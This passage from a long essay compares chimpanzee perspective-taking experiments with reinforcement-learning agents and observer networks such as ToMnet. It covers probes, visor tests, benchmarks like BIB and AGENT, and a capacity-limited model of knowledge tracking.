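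None of these units represents the scene from the dominant's position. To reconstruct the dominant's view, a network would have to work out which of the 121 cells in the egocentric world the dominant can see, but the reward depends on only one of them. Labash and colleagues likewise observe that the subordinate has no incentive to work out more about the dominant's view than whether it contains the food.

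They also consider the objection that their agents learned a coordinate transformation instead of true perspective taking. They reply that similar transformations in the parietal cortex and hippocampus of mammals probably support basic perspective taking in animals too. That is a reasonable guess about one part of perspective taking. But a coordinate transformation also helps an animal reach for a branch, so finding one in a network doesn't show that the network treats the dominant as something that sees.

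*Mind the gap* (2022), by Jaan Aru (one of the 2020 authors) and colleagues, argues that shortcuts can explain many findings about theory of mind in deep learning, because the tasks have been too narrow. A shortcut is a rule that works on the test but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends a version of Morgan's canon, an old principle of animal psychology, under which researchers shouldn't credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut is enough to explain what it does.

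The comparison of coordinates is never wrong in this world, unlike the many shortcuts that depend on an accidental feature of the training examples, such as food that is always on the left. It would fail only if a wall stood between the dominant and the food. An agent that relied on the comparison would then leave safe food alone, while an agent that worked out the dominant's line of sight would eat it. Nobody can run this test on the trained network as it stands, because its input has grids for the food, the two agents and the subordinate's own field of view, but none for walls.

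### Penn and Povinelli's argument

A wall would make the cue more complicated, but it would still be a cue. This is the starting point of a much more general argument about animals by Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything…*. Povinelli had also worked on the Louisiana replication of the chimpanzee tests. The argument runs as follows:

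1. A chimpanzee can't observe what another chimpanzee sees or knows. It can observe only cues, C, such as where the other is, which way it faces and whether its door was open while someone hid the food.
2. If the chimpanzee attributes a state of knowledge, K, to the other, it must infer K from C.
3. It then predicts the other's behaviour, B, from K.
4. The cues therefore already contain everything that the prediction depends on. A chimpanzee that had learned to go straight from C to B would make the same prediction without representing K.
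5. An experiment that gives the subject C and measures only whether it anticipates B can't distinguish the two.

If a subordinate infers what the dominant knows (K) from observable cues (C), then K = g(C). If its behavior (B) depends on that inference, then B = h(K) = h(g(C)), which depends on C alone. For the 2001 experiments, the rule could be that a subordinate should not go after food if a dominant that is present was oriented towards the food earlier. Penn and Povinelli do not have to show that chimpanzees follow this rule, because they claim only that the experiments can't exclude it and that the extra step through K adds nothing to the explanation of the results.

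The argument applies even more strongly to the simulated contest. A real dominant has a state of knowledge (K), whether or not the subordinate represents it. The simulated dominant has only a position and a heading, so it has no K for the subordinate to represent correctly or incorrectly. The program uses the same coordinates that the subordinate receives to calculate whether the dominant "sees" the food.

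Step 4 is the weak point. Some function from C to B always exists, but an animal or a network has to acquire it from limited experience, and its behaviour in new situations shows what it acquired. Tomasello and Call rely on this in their reply. Chimpanzees have succeeded in many different kinds of experiment, and Kano and colleagues describe this convergence as the basis of Call and Tomasello's case for a chimpanzee theory of mind. A sceptic can propose a behavioural rule for each experiment, usually after seeing the result, but the list of rules keeps growing. The single idea that others act on what they have seen accounts for most of the results.

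Andrew Whiten made this reply more precise in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996). Suppose five cues can each show that a competitor hasn't seen some food: its back is turned, its door is shut, a barrier is in the way, it is too far off, or it arrived late. Suppose there are also four useful responses: taking the food now, waiting, approaching quietly, and leading the competitor elsewhere. An animal that links every cue to every response separately needs 5 × 4 = 20 links. If all the cues feed into one intermediate variable that governs all the responses, it needs 5 + 4 = 9. On this view, an animal with such a variable already represents something very like "hasn't seen it", even if it has no idea that others have minds.

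An experimenter could test for the intermediate variable by teaching the animal a sixth cue in connection with one response. If the variable exists, the other three responses should change as well, but if each cue is linked separately to each response, they should not. So the dispute is partly about whether the variable exists and partly about whether to call it a mental state.

Neither reply helps much with Labash and colleagues' agent. Its "level 0" success came in one kind of test, with one set of cues and one decision. An intermediate variable between cues and response saves no links when there is only one response, so the agent's behaviour can't show whether it has such a variable.

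### What linear probes found

A network has an advantage over a chimpanzee here, because researchers can record everything inside it. Labash and colleagues used linear probes to look for the fact that matters. At any moment, the activity of a layer is a list of numbers **z**, such as the 128 outputs of the memory layer. A linear probe calculates

**w** · **z** + b

and guesses "the dominant sees the food" if the result is positive. Researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant b so that the guesses are right as often as possible on some recorded scenes, and they should then check the guesses on others. The network itself doesn't change.

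The probes are linear to limit what they can compute themselves. Suppose the dominant is in column 3. When it faces east, it can see food in column 5 but not in column 1, and when it faces west, the reverse is true. A linear probe on the raw observation adds a weight for the food's column to a weight for the heading. The two visible cases together use the same four weights as the two hidden cases, so their totals are equal, and no choice of weights can make both visible cases positive and both hidden cases negative. If a linear probe succeeds on a later layer, some earlier part of the network must have combined position and heading.

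Labash and colleagues fitted probes to every layer of all four agents, and the probes detected visibility reliably in three of them. Accuracy rose through the layers, peaked around the last convolutional layer and the memory layer, and fell slightly near the output.

The first of those two peaks is hard to interpret, because the network has only one convolutional layer and the headings enter after it. In an opening scene, positions without headings can't support an accuracy above 58 per cent. The phrase may refer to the fully connected layers that follow. Or the probes may have used scenes from later in the episodes, when the subordinate's own route reveals the answer because it will have approached unseen food and avoided seen food.

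The result shows that the network's activity contains information about whether the dominant sees the food, but this would almost certainly be true of any network that succeeds at the task. One step away from the food, the network must output an estimate of about 1,000 points if the dominant can't see the food and slightly below zero if it can, so its activity must differ between the two situations. In this world, "the dominant sees the food" and "eating the food loses the agent 1,000 points" are true in exactly the same scenes, so a probe that detects one also detects the other.

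Comparison with an untrained network of the same design would help a little, because even random weights mix positions with headings, and a probe can sometimes use that mixture to detect visibility. To separate visibility from value, the designers would have to change the rewards. They could add a dominant of a different colour that never punishes, so that food in its view is safe. If a probe trained on scenes with the punishing dominant also detected visibility in scenes with the harmless one, the network would be tracking what a dominant sees and not just what the food is worth. The probe might well fail, since a harmless dominant's view has no effect on the reward and training would not favour computing it.

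### Changing the activity instead of reading it

A probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. The detected activity could be a by-product that affects nothing later on. Researchers can test this by altering the activity while the agent is playing and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

Suppose that the dominant's back is turned and the agent is walking towards the food. The researchers let **w** · **z** have its usual value for scenes in which the dominant sees the food, call it t, and replace the activity **z** with

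**z**′ = **z** + [(t − **w** · **z**) / (**w** · **w**)] **w**

This is the smallest change that makes the probe's score equal t, and it leaves activity at right angles to **w** unchanged. If the agent now turns away from the food, the network was using activity along **w**. A change of the same size in a random direction should have little effect, and the agent should still walk about normally. Otherwise, the researchers may simply have disrupted the agent. They would also have to repeat the change at later steps, since the agent will observe the dominant again and may correct itself.

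Such an experiment would add evidence that the agent uses the information the probes detect. It would still not show whether the network represents that the dominant can see the food or only that the food is not worth approaching, because lowering the network's estimate of the food's value would also make the agent turn away. Separating the two requires a second task in which visibility calls for a different response. The agent might earn points for showing food to a partner, so that food in the partner's view is worth approaching and food out of view is not. If the same change in the network's activity made the agent abandon food in the contest and approach it in the partner task, the network would have an intermediate variable of Whiten's kind. *Mind the gap* recommends that researchers focus on examining networks' representations and study theory of mind in complex, open-ended environments.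 The two suggestions depend on each other, since a network trained on one narrow decision may have few representations worth studying.

### The opaque-visor test

Critics of the food contests proposed a different test for animals, which became known as the goggles test. Cecilia Heyes suggested it in 1998, and Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later refined it. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. Two people then put the goggles on, and the chimpanzee can beg from either. It has never watched anyone else wear them before, so it has had no chance to learn how people in red or blue rims behave. If it begs from the person whose goggles are transparent, it seems to be applying its own experience of seeing to somebody else.

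Chimpanzees failed a version by Vonk and Povinelli that used buckets with opaque or see-through visors. Human infants did better in a related test by Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks (2008). At 18 months, infants who had worn an opaque blindfold followed a blindfolded adult's gaze less than infants who had worn a trick blindfold they could see through did.

In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) gave chimpanzees both gaze-following and competitive versions of the test. In the first experiment, 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda spent eight minutes with either an opaque or a fly-screen mask on a handle. An experimenter then held up a mask that looked the same and turned towards a toy on the left or right. The chimpanzees looked at the correct side in about 60 per cent of trials, whichever mask they had experienced (P = 0.913).

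In the second experiment, chimpanzees could steal food from an experimenter, who first established herself as a competitor by taking away food they were trying to get. She then sat between two boxes of food, one with an opaque lid and one with a screen lid. She could always see through the screen from her side, but the chimpanzee could see through it only when the lid was open. With both lids closed, the chimpanzee had to remember the screen to know that she would see its hand inside that box. The 18 chimpanzees tested preferred to steal from the opaque box.

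Karg and colleagues suggest that gaze following may be too quick and automatic to reveal what a chimpanzee understands. Turning to look takes little effort, and an animal that doesn't look could miss a snake. Susan Hurley argues in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003) that animals can have genuine reasons for acting that are confined to particular contexts, "islands of practical rationality", without the general concepts needed to use those reasons everywhere. A chimpanzee could then take a competitor's view into account when stealing food but not in other situations, so it might understand seeing without showing it in both tests. But this makes the ability harder to test for, because failure in other contexts no longer counts against it.

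Kano and colleagues' barrier video combined the visor idea with a test of false belief. The apes had spent about five minutes with the opaque or see-through barrier beforehand. While the actor was behind it in the video, a character in an ape costume moved the object from one box to the other and then took it away. The actor came back and reached towards a point between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. The researchers scored each ape by

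(time on the original box − time on the other box) / (total time on both boxes)

which is 1 for an ape that looked only at the original box and −1 for one that looked only at the other. The apes that knew the barrier as opaque scored higher (P = 0.033).

The effect is not strong. Only 30 of the 47 apes assigned to the two groups are included in this comparison, and the other measure, which box the apes looked at first, showed no difference (P = 0.46). Kano and colleagues do answer several objections Heyes raised to a similar study of infants. The two groups paid equal attention to the barrier and to the object's removal, the cloth was unlike anything used in the apes' enclosures, and the same experimenter made the same movements with both barriers. Dogs have so far failed a test of this type, as *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports.

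Even a clear success would leave some philosophers unconvinced. A chimpanzee might learn from its own attempts that nobody reacts to things on the far side of the opaque lid. It could then apply this fact about behaviour to a competitor and choose correctly without any idea of seeing. Kristin Andrews, in *Chimpanzee theory of mind* (2005), argued for reasons of this sort that Povinelli and Vonk's test is open to their own objection, and proposed giving up tests of prediction and asking whether chimpanzees look for explanations when someone behaves oddly. Still, the visor test considerably narrows the possible explanations, because any behavioural rule a sceptic proposes must now start from the animal's own experience and extend to others. This step from self to other is a large part of what most people mean by taking a perspective.

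### Giving the visor test to an agent

A gridworld version could run in three stages:

1. The subordinate is alone and searches for food. It sometimes picks up a red or a blue visor. One colour blanks out its field of view for the next ten steps, and the other does nothing. Which colour does which changes from episode to episode, so the agent has to find out each time and keep the answer in memory.
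2. The subordinate plays the ordinary contest, in which the dominant never wears a visor.
3. The researchers stop all further learning. The subordinate tries both visors and then meets a dominant that is facing the food and wearing one of them.

An agent that applied its own experience would eat the food when the dominant wore the blinding colour and leave it when the dominant wore the other. An agent that relied on position and heading would act the same way whichever colour the dominant wore. An agent that had learned to associate the blinding colour with bad outcomes would tend to avoid food that was safe.

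The input format could determine the result in advance. Suppose the network has one input for "I am wearing red" and another for "the dominant is wearing red", and the second is always zero during training. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights on the second input stay at their random starting values, and the network's response at test is arbitrary. A failure would then result from the input format and would not be evidence about perspective taking.

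A fairer version would mark visors in a single grid, in the cell of whichever agent wears one, so that the same small filters process both agents' visors. Sharing weights between the parts of a network that represent self and other would go further. But each change also builds in some of the connection from self to other that the test is supposed to detect, so the researchers would have to report how much they had built in. The chimpanzees presumably had similar help from evolution and from years of living in a group.

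### Which models fit the primate results

There are also explanations between the rich and poor ones discussed so far. In *Multiple representational theories explain non-human primate perspective-taking*, Horschler, Berke and colleagues (2022) built computer models of several theories of how primates deal with what others can see, and compared the models' predictions with published experimental results. Several models that represent mental states, including a human-like theory of mind and some simpler ones, could account for the primates' performance, but the simpler models that did not represent mental states could not.

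The comparison can reject particular behavioural rules, and the simple ones that Horschler and colleagues tried did not work. A sceptic then has to propose a more complicated rule, which makes the appeal to simplicity much weaker. This doesn't refute Penn and Povinelli, whose argument implies that for any successful model that represents mental states, some behavioural rule makes the same predictions.

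The group's later paper, *Differences Between Human and Non-Human Primate Theory of Mind* (2023), also considered effect sizes. The most human-like models correctly predicted the direction of every result, but they predicted implausibly large effects. Models of intermediate complexity fitted best. A human-like model could also fit if primates used it only about one third of the time.

Using a theory of mind only occasionally weakens its measured effect. Suppose the full theory would lead a subordinate to choose the hidden food 95 per cent of the time, and that it otherwise chooses at random between two pieces. If it uses the theory on a third of trials, it will choose the hidden food ⅓ × 95 + ⅔ × 50 = 65 per cent of the time overall. An animal that always used a cruder representation could produce the same figure, so this result alone can't separate the two accounts. Distinguishing 65 per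 cent from chance would also take many trials, which may partly explain why small studies of chimpanzees disagree.

Labash and colleagues' agent is far more consistent than the chimpanzees, so its scores don't resemble theirs in this respect. But long practice on a single task, with a clear signal and nothing to fear, would explain the difference whatever the agent represents.

### Why a limited observer would track knowledge before belief

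We also have a reason to expect intermediate representations from any observer with limited capacity. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, distinguish two ways of keeping track of another individual. An observer can store a separate copy of what the other believes, which may differ from its own beliefs, or it can keep only its own picture of the world and tag each fact by whether the other has access to it. They call the tagging strategy factive because it deals only in facts. It takes fewer cognitive resources, but it can't represent a mistaken competitor's false belief, only that the competitor doesn't know.

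The model is a hiding game with N boxes. Someone puts an item in a random box B, and an actor sees this with probability Pr(A). With probability Pr(D), someone then puts the item in another randomly drawn box, possibly B again, without the actor seeing. The item ends up in box S. The actor goes to the box where it saw the item, or picks at random if it saw nothing. An observer who saw everything has to predict the actor's choice Y.

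The observer can't keep all the details. It compresses what it observed, X = {A, D, B}, into a record Z, and the best way of doing so solves

maximise I(Y; Z | S) subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The limit C is the observer's capacity. The condition "| S" means that a record counts only for the information it adds beyond the item's true location, which the observer is assumed to know already because it might want the item for itself.

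In the main example there are three boxes, Pr(A) is 0.2 and Pr(D) is 0.05. The actor knows where the item is if it saw the hiding and nobody interfered afterwards, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. A record with just two states, "knows" and "doesn't know", therefore takes

−0.19 log₂ 0.19 − 0.81 log₂ 0.81 ≈ 0.70 bits

Recording whatever the actor believes takes about 1.04 bits. A mixed strategy, which records the content of a belief only when somebody has interfered, takes about 0.80 bits and predicts just as well. The factive record gives worse predictions only when the actor saw the item and someone then interfered, which happens in one round in a hundred.

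Quillien and Taylor-Davies worked out the best strategy for three capacities and tested each in four situations.

| Situation | C = 0 | C = 0.5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor knows where the item is | Leans towards the item's box | Expects the item's box | Expects the item's box most strongly |
| Actor saw nothing | Leans towards the item's box | Expects any box | Expects any box |
| Actor has a false belief | Leans towards the item's box | Expects almost any box | Expects the box where the actor saw the item |
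| Item taken out and put back unseen | Leans towards the item's box | Expects almost any box | Expects the item's box |

The observer with no capacity makes the same prediction every time. The middle observer resembles chimpanzees in that it distinguishes competitors that know from those that don't, but not ignorant competitors from mistaken ones. In the last row, someone removes the item and returns it to the same box. The actor's belief is still true, yet the middle observer does worse than the observer with no capacity, because it drops the tag "knows" when the item moves and cannot restore it. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques also fail in this situation, although they succeed in closely matched ones where the other individual has ordinary knowledge. Following the rule "competitors go where they last saw food" would produce the right prediction here, so the failure is evidence against that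 rule, which sceptics often favour, as well as against full belief tracking.

The model has clear limits. Young children who fail false-belief tests usually expect the actor to go to the item's real location, but the middle observer has only a slight bias in that direction. The factive strategy also no longer emerged when Quillien and Taylor-Davies penalized the observer for having its own record of the item.

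In the food contest, a trained subordinate has a record of the food's location, because it needs the location to eat. Beyond that, the task rewards only a tag for whether the dominant can see the food, which takes at most one bit. Labash and colleagues' agent may have such a tag. The probe results are compatible with one, but they are equally compatible with a tag for food that would lose the agent points.

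The analysis suggests that what agents learn to track in richer contests will depend on how often their competitors are mistaken. It favours factive strategies where unwitnessed moves are rare, and belief tracking where such moves are common and competitors usually see the first hiding. With the settings above, the actor has a false belief in fewer than one round in a hundred. An agent trained under such settings would lose very little by treating mistaken competitors as ignorant, and its failure on a false-belief test might show only that training gave it no reason to learn the difference.

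## Can a network that only watches predict that another agent is mistaken?

A network that has to predict another agent's every move benefits more from tracking false beliefs than a subordinate in the food contest does, because each of the agent's mistakes that it fails to foresee makes its predictions worse. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind built such a network, ToMnet. It observed other agents in a gridworld and correctly predicted that an agent that had missed a change would go back to where it had last seen its target. Chimpanzees failed to exploit this kind of mistake in the cup game of Kaminski, Call and Tomasello. But in ToMnet's gridworld, whether an agent saw a change depended on how far away it was, so a rule about distance would produce much the same predictions.

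### The three parts of ToMnet

ToMnet deals with one agent at a time. It receives records of a few past episodes, the current episode up to some moment, and a map of the world at that moment. This input doesn't identify the agent or include what the agent wants or how far it can see. The researchers trained the network's three parts together.

| Part | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
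| Character network | Complete past episodes of this agent, usually four | Eight numbers that describe the agent |
| Mental-state network | The current episode up to the previous step, and the eight numbers | 32 numbers for each of the 121 cells |
| Prediction network | Both of these results, and the map as it is now | The agent's next move, the objects it will eat, and the cells it will visit |

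Let τ₁, τ₂ and so on be the records of past episodes, and let f and g be neural networks. Then

e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + …

e_mental = g(current episode up to the previous step, e_char)

The character network adds up its results for each past episode, so it can take any number of episodes in any order. Its input at each step is a set of 11 × 11 grids marking the walls, the objects and the agent, along with the agent's move.

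Training penalises poor predictions. For the next move, the penalty is −log π̂(a), where π̂(a) is the probability ToMnet gave to the agent's actual move a. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. The other predictions have similar penalties. When ToMnet predicts which cells the agent will visit, a visit k steps ahead counts in proportion to γᵏ, and ToMnet makes separate predictions with γ equal to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Training ran through 2 million batches of 16 examples in all but the simplest experiment.

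Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish what ToMnet learns about agents in general, which is stored in its weights, from what it works out about one agent while watching it. Their simplest experiment used agents that picked among five actions at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent had a strong favourite. In another, most agents spread their choices widely. The ideal estimate that an agent will repeat an action it has just taken once is

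(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

where α is small if agents tend to have favourites. With α = 0.01 this gives 96 per cent, and with α = 3 it gives 25 per cent, although the observation is the same. ToMnet learned to approximate these ideal estimates for whichever population it had trained on.

A later experiment measured what two parts, the character network and the mental-state network, contribute. The observed agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. For new agents, the average penalty on next-move predictions was 1.12 with neither part (equivalent to a typical probability of 33 per cent for the correct move), 0.86 with the character network alone (42 per cent), 0.98 with the mental-state network alone (38 per cent) and 0.73 with both (48 per cent).

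### Agents that could be mistaken

The false-belief experiment used agents that had memory and saw only the 5 × 5 block of cells centered on them. The maze contained a subgoal and four other objects, one of which the agent preferred. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the subgoal and 1 for eating its preferred object. Eating any of the other three earned nothing and ended the episode, so the best plan was to visit the subgoal first and then the preferred object.

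When the agent stepped on the subgoal, the four other objects had a 10% chance of instantly swapping places. If they swapped outside its view, its memory, and therefore its next move, stayed the same as if nothing had happened. For the purpose of prediction, it held a false belief. The agents had trained with these swaps, so they also learned to correct themselves when they arrived and found the wrong object.

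The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 new ones, with each set made from only ten networks. For each type of agent, they trained 33 networks from different random starts, kept the best 20, and split these evenly between training and testing ToMnet. They turned each network into four agents by swapping objects in its input, so that a network that had learned to seek the blue object would seek the pink one instead. The new agents were therefore new individuals of a type ToMnet had been trained on.

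### The Sally–Anne test on a grid

In the Sally–Anne test for children, a character leaves an object in one place and someone moves it while she is away. The child, who saw the move, has to say where the character will look. In the gridworld version, the researchers led an agent along a fixed route past its preferred blue object to the subgoal. When it got there, the objects either swapped places or stayed where they were. If they stayed, the agent's best move was to turn back to the left. The researchers could lengthen the route so that the agent couldn't see the blue object's original place when the swap happened.

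They measured how much the swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back:

Δ = [π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap) × 100%

If an agent turns left with probability 0.8 when nothing has moved and 0.2 after a swap, Δ is 75 per cent. If the swap makes no difference, Δ is zero.

The agents became much less likely to turn back when the swap was in view, but turned back as before when it was out of view. ToMnet observed every swap and still predicted both patterns. Both matter, because an observer that ignored all swaps would also have been correct about the ones the agents couldn't see.

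The researchers then tested ToMnet in ordinary mazes, without a fixed route. They let agents run until they reached the subgoal and kept the episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way. For each one they compared the agent's next move with and without a swap. If P and Q are the two sets of action probabilities and M is their average, the difference is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

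This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different. For the agents, it was often above zero for swaps within two cells and was zero beyond that. ToMnet's predictions also changed less for distant swaps, but the effect didn't drop abruptly at two cells, and ToMnet wrongly predicted that some swaps the agent couldn't see would affect the agent's next move. It correctly predicted that agents would change course later, after discovering that the objects had moved.

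The most surprising result came from an observer trained only on episodes without swaps. Its predictions followed the same pattern even though it had never seen an agent act on a false belief. In Quillien and Taylor-Davies's analysis, observers with little capacity to spare have little reason to track beliefs if others are rarely mistaken. The result seems to conflict with this, but ToMnet may not be so limited, since its mental-state network outputs 3,872 numbers for a single agent.

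Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin describe ToMnet-N, an open-source reworking of ToMnet, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). They left out the mental-state network, hoping to discourage shortcuts, and trained the model on more varied maps. It predicted agents' paths accurately, including in a false-belief test. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin attribute this success mainly to pattern recognition, since about 10 per cent of the training consisted of false-belief scenarios.

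They report no test of that explanation, such as training without those scenarios. Practice on false beliefs can't be the whole explanation for the original ToMnet, because the version trained without swaps had no such practice. That version could still have learned some other pattern that works in both cases.

### Sight or distance

An agent in this world sees a square window around itself, and walls do not block its view. An agent with a 5 × 5 view therefore sees exactly the cells that are at most two rows and two columns away. An observer could pass the tests by learning that changes far from an agent don't affect its next move. Distance is thus another visibility cue, and it raises the same problem as the headings in Labash and colleagues' contest.

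A rule about distance would also explain how ToMnet managed without swaps in training. In those episodes, the current map and the record of earlier steps always agreed about where an object was. But an object that the agent had never come near could not attract it, wherever it was on the map. ToMnet could have learned to use the current map for nearby objects and the agent's earlier route for distant ones. When a swap first made the map and the record disagree, this rule would give the right prediction.

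Distance also explains the blurred edge more easily than sight does. All the agents in this experiment had the same field of view, so differences in how far they could see can't have caused the blur. If ToMnet had learned that distant things matter less, we would expect a gradual decline. But neural networks often learn a smooth approximation to a sharp boundary, so the blur is only weak evidence against a representation of sight.

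Distance alone can't explain the results of a further experiment, in which ToMnet trained on agents with different fields of view. Suppose the objects swap three cells away from an agent. An agent with a 9 × 9 view sees up to four cells away and notices the swap, while an agent with a 3 × 3 view sees only the adjacent cells and misses it. The map and the distance may be identical in both cases, so ToMnet has to use the agent's behaviour in past episodes to predict different behaviour. Its predictions did differ in the right direction. When the researchers forced ToMnet's description of each agent to be as compact as possible, the descriptions grouped by field of view. Blind agents and those with a 3 × 3 view were easy to tell apart, while those with 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 views largely overlapped.

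ToMnet does more than apply a fixed rule about distance, because it estimates something about each agent and uses the estimate to predict which changes will affect that agent. The estimate resembles the intermediate variable that Whiten proposed as a sign of mind-reading, since it draws on several kinds of past behaviour and several predictions depend on it. A sceptic can still describe the estimate as the distance at which an agent reacts to things, with no reference to seeing. The researchers could have separated the two descriptions by adding opaque walls. An agent known to react to objects four cells away should miss a swap two cells away behind a wall, and only an observer that had learned something about lines of sight would predict this. The observer would need some experience of such walls, though preferably not in combination with swaps.

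### Predicting what an agent would report

The tests so far concern what agents do. To predict beliefs more directly, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents an extra output giving the probability that each object is in each of the 121 cells or is gone. The agents learned to make these estimates as accurate as their observations allowed. ToMnet then learned to predict the estimates from the agents' movements, using the actual estimates as the correct answers during training.

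ToMnet's predictions of an agent's reports changed when a swap happened within the agent's view but not when it happened outside it, though the boundary was again not sharp. ToMnet also correctly predicted that agents with a narrow view would more often report objects in the wrong place.

These reports are beliefs in a limited sense. They come from the same memory that guides the agent's moves but don't affect those moves, so an agent could in principle report one place and go to another. The method also needs correct answers, which the researchers could get because they had built the agents. A chimpanzee has no access to what its competitor would report. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably won't scale for this reason, and they suggest that people may use knowledge of their own mental states instead.

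Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, took up that suggestion. Their observer learns about beliefs from the decisions it makes when it can see only part of the world, then applies what it has learned to others. It learned to predict others' intentions and actions sooner and more accurately when it learned to attribute beliefs at the same time. The benefit held even when the agents it watched had different bodies, and it was larger for the parts of their behaviour that depended on beliefs. The opaque-visor test checks for this step from self to other in animals. The designers built the step into this model, so the results show that it is useful but not that a network would discover it unaided.

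Other successors changed how the observer stores what it has seen. Bianco and colleagues describe work by Nguyen and Gonzalez (2022) that used a setting similar to ToMnet's but based the observer on instance-based learning, a theory of human decision-making. Such an observer stores individual cases and predicts from those that best match the present one. ToMMY adds a separate memory to a neural network. By contrast, ToMnet's character network adds its past episodes together, so the prediction network can't look up a particular one. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, lists ToMMY among recent efforts and judges nearly all past work in the field partial, because researchers chose a technique before defining what a machine theory of mind should do.

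### Tests in unfamiliar situations

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that ToMnet was trained and tested on the same kind of maze. Their benchmark, BIB, is based on experiments with infants and uses test scenes that differ from the training scenes. A model watches eight short scenes in which an agent moves around a gridworld. It is then shown two possible continuations, one plausible and one implausible, and succeeds if it rates the implausible one as more surprising, which guessing would achieve 50 per cent of the time.

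Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet, after training them on simpler combinations of the elements in the tests. In one task, an agent repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place until the two are swapped. Infants expect the agent to keep going to the same object, but the networks scored 26, 48 and 48 per cent. The lowest-scoring network had learned that the agent preferred a place. The other two mostly expected the agent to go to the closer object. All three scored between 48 and 50 per cent on a task that required them to keep different agents' preferences separate. They predicted short routes very well, scoring about 99 per cent in one test, but the two networks with memory expected efficient routes even from agents that had been taking pointless detours.

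A second benchmark, AGENT, uses animated three-dimensional scenes. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) adapted ToMnet to these scenes and called the result ToMnet-G. They compared it with a Bayesian model that already contained a planner and a physics simulator and had to infer only quantities such as how much the agent valued each object. Each model's score is how often it gave the higher surprise rating to the surprising video.

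| Observer | Trained on every type of scene | One type left out of training | One whole scenario left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet-G | 90% | 65% | 71% |
| Bayesian model | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Individual human | 91% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

ToMnet-G averaged 90 per cent accuracy partly by using a cue, the difficulty of reaching each object. It was right every time in scenes where the object the agent liked less was also harder to reach. When both objects were equally hard to reach, so that only the agent's preference could predict its choice, the network's accuracy fell to 57 per cent in one type of scene and 67 per cent in another. Shu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to expect agents to avoid the harder obstacle.

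ToMnet-G failed most strikingly when its training left out scenes in which an agent passes through a wall. It then gave the higher surprise rating to the impossible path in only 5 per cent of comparisons. This is a failure in modelling walls at least as much as in modelling agents, and the Bayesian model had the relevant physics built in. The amount of data also matters, as Shu and colleagues say that training on AGENT's 1,920 scenes alone is not enough.

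Neither benchmark includes false beliefs. But to predict where a mistaken agent will go, an observer has to know which object the agent wants, and networks of this family often failed to identify it when the layout changed. Good predictions about false beliefs in familiar mazes may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presents a Bayesian model as a solution to BIB, which suggests that built-in assumptions about agents are useful there too.

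### Observers with something to gain

ToMnet sees the whole map, so it never has to account for information it has missed. It has nothing to gain or lose from what happens, and its predictions don't affect the agent it watches. A subordinate competing for food sees only part of the scene and has to act on any prediction it makes.

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) puts agents in a position closer to the subordinate's. Three or four agents move around a grid and exchange pieces of information, and they benefit from telling others something new to them. Every agent can see the whole grid but hears only its immediate neighbours, so if two others meet at a distance, it has to guess what they told each other. An agent that has collected every piece can visit its own base for a large reward, but it then forgets what it learned from others, so the agents have to keep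 track of knowledge that can disappear as well as grow.

An "oracle" agent, which received a complete list of who knew what, earned 127 per cent more on average than a standard agent without memory. That comparison overstates the value of knowing what other agents know, because the list also included what the oracle itself knew, which the standard agent couldn't remember. The researchers also designed agents that kept their own list. The best of these earned 42 per cent more on average than a standard agent with a general-purpose memory. With four agents and four pieces of information on a 6 × 6 grid, the oracle averaged 70 points, the best agent with its own list 40 and the standard agent without memory 34. But the researchers wrote most of the rules for updating the list, so the agents had to learn how to use it, not how to work out what others knew.

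Sclar and colleagues also wrote short tests of particular skills, and the agents mostly failed them. Even the oracle chose wrongly every time in the simplest test on the smaller grid, so a lack of information about who knew what can't explain all the failures. The agents scored best on a test that was supposed to be among the hardest. It required an agent to anticipate where a second agent would go to meet a third, which depends on what the second thinks the third knows. The oracle succeeded 76 per cent of the time and the agent without memory 74 per cent, even though the agent without memory can't have kept track of what anyone had heard. Sclar and colleagues suspect that it was responding to the second agent's movement. The chimpanzee experimenters removed similar cues by keeping the dominant's door shut.

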